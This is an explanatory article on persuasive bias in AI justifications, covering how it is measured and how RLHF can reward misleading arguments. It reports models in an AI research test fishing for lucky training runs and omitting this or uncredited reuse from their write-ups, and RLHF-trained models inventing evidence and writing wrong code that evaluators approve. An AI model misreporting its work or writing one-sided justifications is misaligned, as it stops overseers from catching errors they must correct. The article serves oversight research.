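# Persuasive bias in AI-written justifications: how it misleads human overseers, how to measure it, and which formats resist it

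## Justifications, overseers and persuasive bias

When an AI system recommends a diagnosis, proposes a software change or reports the result of an experiment, it often supplies a *justification*, a text that supports its answer. The *overseer* is the person who must approve, reject or correct the output. Overseers usually have far less time than it would take to redo the work, so they judge it largely by the justification. A justification has *persuasive bias* when it tends to raise approval without making the overseer any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers who study how people use computers worked on related problems long before AI systems could write fluent prose. Language models have made persuasive bias a more pressing problem because they can produce good-sounding reasons for almost any answer.

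*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each. The models had to invent a technique for post-training (the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data) and beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% once the testers allowed for how much it slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

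The models' write-ups made the work look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets random variation make a useless method look good, and both acknowledged this in the transcripts of their work. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups gave long explanations of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Yet Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The testers were not misled, but they had the transcripts and checked each result, which takes much of the time that an AI researcher is supposed to save. Someone with only the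 write-up would have had less reason to doubt the work.

### From task to decision

More ordinary cases follow the same steps: a task, an AI output, a justification, the overseer's reading of it, and a decision. Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software itself, to cut the running costs of its customer database. The agent proposes deleting a column called "legacy region" from the table of orders. Its justification is that no query has read the column in the last 30 days and that deleting it will shorten the nightly backup by eleven minutes. The overseer, an engineer with forty such requests to clear before lunch, reads the justification and approves the deletion. Both claims are true, but the quarterly tax report, which last ran seven weeks ago, needs that column and will fail the next time it runs.

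The engineer's approval is *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so the engineer may distrust the agent and still approve. The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting outputs that are right, as an overseer who refuses everything does whenever the AI is right.

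Whether she could have caught the mistake depends on the *verification cost*, the time and effort it takes to check a claim. She could confirm the sentence about the last 30 days with one look at the query log. To learn whether anything will ever need the column again, she would have to search every scheduled job in the company. The decision depended on this second question, but the justification gave her the claim that was easy to check.

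A single bad approval does not prove persuasive bias, since she might have approved the bare proposal too. Detecting the bias requires comparing many decisions made with and without the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer reviews 50 right and 50 wrong proposals without justifications, and approves 35 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. On a comparable hundred with justifications, she approves 42 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Her *false approval rate*, the share of wrong outputs that she approves, has risen from 30% to 48%. Her *discrimination*, meaning how well she separates right outputs from wrong ones whatever her overall rate of approval, has barely changed. The gap between her approval rates for right and wrong proposals was 40 percentage points and is now 36. The change is in her *approval threshold*, the amount of apparent support she needs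 before she approves, which has fallen, so she approves more outputs of both kinds.

This pattern can look like success when most proposals are right, because approving more proposals then produces more correct decisions. If 90 of every 100 proposals were right, the same change in her approval rates would raise her correct decisions from 70 to about 81. She would still approve nearly half of the wrong ones, possibly including the deletion that breaks the tax report.

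The agent's two sentences are a *one-sided justification*, which gives only the reasons in favour of the output. A *contrastive justification* also gives the reasons against it. Here, it would add that a 30-day log cannot rule out jobs that run once a quarter. The agent might also state how confident it is. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If the agent is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the proposals it marks "90% sure" will be sound.

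The way models are trained gives some reason to expect one-sided justifications. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. A rater who likes a confident case for the deletion and is never told about the tax report will rate that case highly.

To study such effects in controlled experiments, researchers have a judge stand in for the overseer. In *consultancy*, one AI adviser argues to the judge for one answer, whether it is right or wrong. In the deletion example, the agent would be told to defend the deletion whether or not it was safe. In *debate*, two AI advisers argue for opposing answers, so another system would argue for keeping the column.

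### True, faithful, plausible, useful

A justification is *true* if its statements are correct, and *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. It is *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader, and *useful* if it helps the overseer tell right outputs from wrong ones. A justification can have any one of these properties without the others, but people easily take one as a sign of the rest.

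If the agent had written "The orders table has fourteen columns", the statement might be true, but it would have played no part in the agent's choice, would not sound like a reason and would not help the engineer. If the agent instead picked every column with "legacy" in its name and wrote that legacy columns are never in use, it would be describing faithfully how it chose. But the claim would be false, and the engineer would find it implausible because she knows of several legacy columns in daily use. It also wouldn't help her tell good proposals from bad ones, because the agent writes the same sentence for all of them. "No query has read this column in the past year" would be merely plausible if the agent had never opened the logs and would have written the same about any column.

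Oddly, a justification can be useful even when it is false, absurd, and unrelated to how the agent chose. Suppose the agent gives one that cites a query log from 1926. If blunders like this come mostly with wrong proposals, they are a good warning to the engineer.

Mixtures are more common in practice. Owen and Bye also tried a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and at one point it searched the code for that name. Its account of the work could seem plausible to a reader but was not faithful, because it mentioned neither SDPO nor any use of existing methods.

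*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether plausible explanations are also useful. Language models explained forecasts of a household's electricity use, using a method whose explanations had earlier scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 on qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Judges, which were also language models, then did five tasks with and without the explanations. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of them. In one task, judges estimated how far off a forecast was. They chose the right error range 41.7% of the time with the underlying figures alone and 39.2% of the time with the explanation as well, a difference too small to count as an effect. The finding does not carry over directly to people, but it does show that a high score for a text's quality is no evidence that the text improves decisions.

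### How persuasive bias differs from lying and from good persuasion

A lie usually requires an intent to deceive and a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Persuasive bias requires neither. The agent's two sentences about the column were true, but its choice of which true things to mention was enough to create the bias, whatever its intent. One could reasonably object that leaving out a known flaw is also deception, and the transcripts offer some support for this in the case of Fable 5 and Sol. But most overseers will not have time to read the transcripts, and even with them Owen and Bye could not determine intent. Persuasive bias is defined by its effect on the overseer's decisions, which one can measure without knowing the intent. By contrast, "persuasion" in psychology and political science normally covers only intentional influence, as Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026)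 note in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*.

Approval can also rise without bias. If the agent had searched all the scheduled jobs and attached the results, the engineer could have approved the deletion of unused columns with more confidence. For the "legacy region" column, the same search would have found the tax report, and she would have refused. In this case, approval rises because the outputs are right, and she gets better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. But she cannot distinguish this from bias by how convinced she feels, because a good justification and a biased one may both leave her sure of her decision.

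### The older hope that explanations would expose errors

The field of explainable AI developed around systems that explain their predictions, for example by highlighting the words that led a program to classify a review as positive. Many researchers hoped that people would notice when an explanation made no sense and overrule the machine. Early experiments looked encouraging because people who had AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone.

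Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a weakness in this evidence. In the studies they compared, the AI alone was more accurate than either people alone or people working with the AI. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is more accurate in this way, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, whether or not it helps them spot errors.

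Their own experiments, with 1,626 participants, removed this advantage by using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. In every condition, people with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not help significantly more than showing confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with little net change. In a pilot study, also highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer weakened this effect but did not raise overall accuracy.

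Other studies from the period had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who chose between two options with no AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations brought no particular further benefit. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in a 2022 meta-analysis. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, the meta-analysis covered 44 studies from 9 papers and found explanations more effective with text than with tables of data. Marusich and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that explanations that give rules or weighted factors typically do not improve people's decisions.

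Marusich and colleagues tested explanations in fluent prose, rather than highlighted words, with 320 people and predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the frontier. Participants decided whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw the prediction alone, or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ detectably between these conditions. The explanations did make people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, as one would expect from a lower approval threshold. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. That result is tentative, and the most extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so persuasiveness was not the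 only thing that varied. On the other hand, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, while an engineer who deletes a column may wait weeks to find out, and so has less chance to correct her habits.

### Automation bias in European law

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's current rule on human oversight. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, defined as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, objects that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This objection applies to the engineer's case, because knowing about automation bias would not shorten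 her queue or tell her about the tax report.

As of early December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

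## Measuring whether a justification helps or misleads a human decision

In the basic experiment, researchers take a set of AI outputs, some right and some wrong, and show each one to some people with its justification and to others without it. They assign people at random so that the two groups are comparable, and nobody judges the same output twice. The researchers must also know which outputs are wrong, either because the true answer is on record or because they planted the errors. If the groups' approvals differ by more than chance would explain, the justification caused the difference.

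When one model writes both the answer and the reasons, it takes some care to keep the answers the same across styles. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its predictions in three styles, and changing the style changed the prediction in 2 of 58 cases about income and 3 of 58 about students. They dropped those cases. Otherwise, a persuasive style could have looked harmful only because the model predicted worse when writing in it.

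### Discrimination and approval threshold

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 proposals, 80 sound and 20 flawed, without justifications, and a comparable overseer reviews the same proposals with them.

| | Without justification | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Flawed proposals approved (of 20) | 6 (30%) | 12 (60%) |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 84% |
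| Discrimination (d′) | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Approval threshold (c) | −0.16 | −0.95 |
| Total cost, at 10 per false approval and 1 per false rejection | 76 | 124 |

Accuracy rises from 78% to 84% because most of the proposals are sound, but the false approval rate doubles from 30% to 60%.

Signal detection theory separates the two things that could have changed, the overseer's discrimination and her approval threshold. In this theory, each proposal gives the overseer an impression of how sound it is. Sound proposals tend to give better impressions than flawed ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. In the standard version, each set follows a bell curve of the same width, and the overseer approves any proposal whose impression falls above a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The approval threshold, written c, is the position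 of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

One cannot observe impressions, but one can work back to the curves from the two approval rates. The function z does this by turning a percentage into a position on a bell curve: z(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve lies. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas are:

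d′ = z(approval rate for right outputs) − z(false approval rate)

c = −½ × [z(approval rate for right outputs) + z(false approval rate)]

Without the justification, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. With it, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(60%) is 0.253, so d′ is 1.39 and c is −0.95. A d′ of 0 would mean that the overseer could not tell sound proposals from flawed ones, and a negative c means that she leans towards approval. Her discrimination is therefore almost unchanged, but her threshold for approval is much lower. A justification that helped might lead her to approve 72 sound proposals and 2 flawed ones, for a d′ of 2.56.

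The simple gap between the two approval rates was good enough for the engineer's database requests, but it gives a different impression here. It shrinks from 50 percentage points to 35, as if she had become worse at the task. Part of that drop is a ceiling effect, because when someone approves nearly everything, both rates approach 100% and the gap has to narrow. The d′ formula corrects for this, but only if the bell curves describe her impressions reasonably well. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative called A′, which doesn't need that assumption and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. In the example, A′ falls slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. None of these measures shows that the text gave her any real help.

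*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. If the flawed output is treated as the signal, d′ stays the same but c changes sign, so readers may find c reversed elsewhere in the literature. The same formulas also work when the judge is a language model, or a person who hears two AI advisers argue.

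### When a lower threshold does harm

Whether the justifications in the example help depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If approving a flawed proposal does 10 units of harm and rejecting a sound one does 1, the overseer's mistakes without justifications do 6 × 10 + 16 × 1 = 76 units of harm. With justifications, the total is 12 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 124. The justifications add six false approvals and remove twelve false rejections, so they reduce total harm only if a false approval is less than twice as harmful as a false rejection.

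Signal detection theory also gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

best c = ln[(flawed ÷ sound) × (cost of a false approval ÷ cost of a false rejection)] ÷ d′

The best threshold for the overseer without justifications is ln(0.25 × 10) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.67. She was too lenient even without them, and using this threshold would have reduced the cost to about 57. The justifications made her even more lenient. If both mistakes had the same cost, the best threshold would have been about −1.01, close to the one she used with justifications.

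Accuracy alone cannot show any of this, yet it is the most common measure in the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. The last two measures are worse than accuracy because they leave out whether the AI was right. In the example, total approvals rise from 70 to 88, which a company that wants people to adopt its product might well report as progress. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* says more generally that researchers often conflate how much people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are.

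A pattern similar to the invented example appears in real data. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI help and found similar accuracy across them, but people who received a recommendation required less evidence before accepting a match. That experiment varied the form of the help, not just the justification. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied explanations directly. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and according to the paper, the gain should not be interpreted as a better ability to tell the two apart.

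### Who would have been right anyway

An overseer who approves a right answer may have believed it before the AI gave it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

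Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlighted words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

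Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This seems doubtful for the group without highlighting, who kept their first answer almost as often when the advice was right (70%) as when it was wrong (72%). With highlighting, people followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31%. This is some evidence that they were better at telling right advice from wrong, though the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

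RAIR and RSR need to be interpreted together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on the features of a case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only the RAIR result would have favored examples without showing this drawback.

The two ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI start with the same answer, including those in which both are wrong. A justification could make people surer of a shared mistake without changing either ratio. The ratios also don't reflect how often each kind of case occurs or how serious its consequences are. And they can only be calculated when the person makes a decision before seeing the AI's, which many overseers never do; the engineer, for example, had no view about the "legacy region" column until the agent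 proposed deleting it.

When people's first decisions are missing, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often they accept advice by comparing a group that decides alone with a group that sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose 60% of people choose the right answer alone and 80% do when the AI recommends it. That is an increase of 20 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the estimated rate of accepting right advice is 50%. The same calculation for cases with wrong advice gives the rate of accepting wrong advice, and both rates go into the formulas for d′ and c. The method estimates rates for groups but cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

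### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

All the measures so far judge a decision by how it turned out. But someone can sensibly follow an AI that is right nine times in ten and be unlucky with the tenth case. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people instead with an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person sees the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given all that, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The method uses four average payoffs:

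- R₀ is the payoff from always going with the human or always going with the AI, whichever is better overall.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's payoff.
- Rᵐ is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did when the two answers differed.
- B is the payoff that the real people achieved.

R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as shares of it:

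reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Suppose a person and an AI are each right in 70 of 100 cases and disagree in 40. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 20 of those 40 and be right in 80 cases overall, 10 more than the person or the AI alone. The actual person follows the AI in 30 of the 40. The best possible result when following it that often is 75 correct cases, and she gets 72. Her reliance loss, from following the AI too often, is (80 − 75) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Her discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is (75 − 72) ÷ 10 = 0.3.

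This distinction changes how to interpret an earlier experiment on explanations. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's law school test questions and found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination. If so, a justification that only makes people more or less willing to agree with the AI would help little. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, so no explanation could have made the team much better than the AI alone.

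This method relies on strong assumptions. It requires a payoff for every outcome, the human's own answer beforehand, and an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could know, which is hard to make when every case is a different piece of text. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect let the ideal decision-maker know the true answer to each case, so some of the "loss" was unavoidable. They report that their conclusions held with a more cautious estimate based on groups of similar cases.

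The framework is harder to apply to justifications that contain new information, because it assumes that an explanation only repackages the case and the AI's answer, so an ideal decision-maker would learn nothing from it. That assumption is reasonable for highlighted words in a review, but it fails when an agent has searched every scheduled job in the company and reports what it found, because the engineer did not have that information before. The benchmark would have to include the search results, or it would understate how well a person could do.

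### Beliefs about accuracy and reported trust

Another approach is to ask people how likely they think the AI is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people read a model's answer with its explanation and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They then measured the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it really was. To do so they sorted the estimates into bins, compared the average estimate in each bin with the share of answers that were actually right, and averaged the differences. The result is the expected calibration error:

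ECE = sum over bins of (estimates in bin ÷ all estimates) × |average estimate − share right|

If people give a group of answers 90% confidence and 60% of them are right, that group contributes a 30-point error, weighted by its size. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the same error for the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer. Participants did not see this probability. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the human error and the model's error. They found a clear gap for all three models they tested.

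They also defined a *discrimination gap* using the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The models' internal confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the explanations had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60. On the bell-curve assumption, that is a d′ of roughly 1 for the models and 0.3 for the people. In a second round of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident without improving their AUC, which is persuasive bias measured by belief instead of approval.

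The models tested were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so the size of the gaps may have changed. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants with an accurate sense of how often a chatbot is usually right would therefore have looked overconfident. ECE also counts both overconfidence and underconfidence as error, without distinguishing between them.

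A better belief does not guarantee a better decision. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, but participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's answer.

Trust ratings are a less direct measure of the decision. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) define a "trust miscalibration gap" as the difference in average self-reported trust, on a 1–7 scale, between misleading explanations of wrong answers and sound explanations of right ones. A gap near zero is worrying because it suggests that people did not notice the difference. But the gap doesn't show how many wrong answers people would have approved, because someone whose trust drops from 6 to 5 may still approve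 the answer.

How much people say they trust or rely on an AI is only loosely related to how they act on its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on the AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighting words made people noticeably more willing to switch to correct advice, but average trust was 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without it. Raees and Papangelis add that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Trust ratings may still help explain people's decisions, but they are a poor substitute for counting approvals when measuring persuasive bias.

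### Common faults in the experiments

Many experiments contain too few wrong outputs to measure the effect of justifications precisely. In the example of 100 proposals, the overseer without justifications approved 6 of 20 flawed ones, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The margin of error on the change in d′ is about ±1. An experiment with only these two overseers could therefore miss a large benefit or serious harm from the justifications, so researchers have to pool many people and cases.

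The formula can fail when there are very few flawed proposals, because if an overseer approves none of them, z is minus infinity. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction in a test of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. But the correction makes the score depend partly on the size of the test. For an overseer who approves no flawed proposals, z is −1.38 if there were 5 of them, −1.98 if there were 20 and −2.58 if there were 100.

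Some studies include no wrong AI outputs. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with AI suggestions for at least one of two tasks, and measured how closely their texts resembled the suggestions. The researchers had checked every suggestion for accuracy beforehand, so the results can show that people borrowed from the AI, which Welzel and Vincent call "adoption", but not that anyone accepted a mistake. Mistakes are also hard to define in open-ended work like this because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

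Adding more errors would help, but it also makes the AI's advice less reliable. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86% accurate, but to get enough errors to study, they selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. The advice participants saw was therefore no better than chance, and anyone who sensed this had good reason to ignore it. Planting errors in a live review queue raises the same issue on a smaller scale.

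Whether a justification helps or harms can depend on how many proposals are flawed. If only 2 in 100 are flawed, and the approval rates and costs are the same as in the example, the total cost falls from 25.6 without justifications to 16.9 with them, because there are so few flawed proposals to approve. The break-even point is at about 5% flawed. Even below that point, the justifications don't help the overseer find the flawed proposals, and an instruction to approve more readily might have worked just as well. The calculation also assumes that her approval rates stay the same when flawed proposals become rare, which only a test at realistic error rates can establish. An experiment should therefore report the two approval rates separately, so that others can work out the consequences for their own mix of cases and costs.

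Some experiments never show people the output without its justification, so they cannot isolate the justification's effect. In the first round by Steyvers and colleagues, everyone read an explanation, so the low AUC might be due to the explanations or to hard questions. The second round came closer to isolating the effect because it mixed full explanations with texts that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants' average AUC was 0.57 for these short texts and 0.54 for long explanations, so the questions were probably hard either way. Comparing people who have AI help with people who have none does not isolate the effect either, because the recommendation alone may account for the whole improvement.

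## How training can reward convincing justifications over correct ones

RLHF can produce persuasive bias without anyone intending it, because it rewards a model for outputs that look right to a rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain the problem with three rewards, which are three ways of scoring the same output:

- The true reward measures what the developers want, such as whether an answer is correct. Finding it can take several experts with no time limit, so developers cannot afford it for every output.
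- The human rating is what one person with limited time makes of the output.
- The proxy reward is the score that training actually uses. It usually comes from a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict human ratings, because people could never rate all the outputs that training generates.

People first rate a sample of outputs, and the reward model learns from their ratings. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. None of these steps uses the true reward.

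Suppose an agent in training twice proposes deleting the "legacy region" column, once with a one-sided justification and once with a contrastive one that warns about quarterly jobs. The deletion is a mistake, so the true reward is equally low for both proposals. But a hurried rater approves the first and rejects the second. The reward model learns to favour justifications like the first, so the agent gets more reward when it leaves out the warning.

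A model can raise its score by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to see. If raters caught every mistake, only the first would work. When they don't, training tends to favor whichever is easier. On questions too hard for the model, hiding mistakes may be the only way to raise its score.

Some ways of exploiting the proxy don't fool people. Wen and colleagues mention a summariser that scored well on an automatic measure even though its summaries were barely readable. Persuasive bias requires errors that also raise the human rating. This could well happen with a reward model, because it learns from people and can pick up their blind spots.

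### When training makes a bad habit more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training strengthens sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Its main theorem holds for any feature of a text that can be scored, so it also covers one-sidedness.

Before training, a model has some probability of giving each possible response to a prompt. Idealised RLHF multiplies each probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the response's reward, and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If g is 1 for responses with the feature and 0 for the rest, then:

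share with the feature after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) ÷ E[e^(βr)]

The covariance (Cov) and the average (E) are both taken over the original model's responses to that prompt. The feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that responses with the feature tend to get the larger multipliers. When β is small, this comes down to a comparison of averages:

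average r of responses with the feature > average r of responses without it

Suppose the agent starts by writing one-sided justifications for 30% of its wrong proposals, and these always score 1 point higher than candid ones. The share rises to 54% with β = 1 and to 90% with β = 3. Under strong pressure, averages can be misleading because a few responses with extremely high rewards may determine the outcome.

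The difference in rewards comes from the raters. Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two responses. For every pair in which only one response has the feature, Shapira and colleagues convert the share p of raters who prefer that response into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and then average over the pairs. If the average is above zero, an ideal reward model will on average score responses with the feature higher. The average can be negative even when most raters prefer the feature in most pairs. If 60% prefer the one-sided text in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average is about −0.09, and light training would make one-sided texts rarer. Raters who seldom notice an omission can therefore still discourage it, if nearly all of them reject the one-sided text in the pairs where they do notice.

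Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user pushed towards a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common where the reward favoured it and rarer where the reward favoured correction, as the theory predicts. The experiment tested only agreement with a user, so it doesn't show how often reward models favour one-sided defences of a model's own answer.

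The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops the feature from spreading, which is to subtract some reward from every response that has it. In the agent example, the right amount is 1 point. But this requires a reliable way to detect the feature, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested the mechanism on people by training small models with RLHF and having evaluators judge outputs from before and after that training, without telling them which was which. In the reading task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage.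 In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers tried two proxy rewards for the reading task. The task-specific one predicted how people in an earlier study had judged arguments about similar passages. The general one predicted preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of its tests (34 on average). Participants in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

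| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in overall approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The false approval rates cover only questions each model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds) than on those from the earlier version (540 seconds).

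With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If about half of the model's answers were right, evaluators must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. A lower approval threshold alone could not cause this, so they must also have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it became more convincing afterwards. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics that persuaded an evaluator. In another case, it quoted selected lines from a science fiction story to argue that the rulers of Earth were aliens, when they were robots. Its arguments also became more consistent, whereas before RLHF it might begin by defending one answer and finish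 by defending the other.

The programs had no written justification, but they too became harder to check. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

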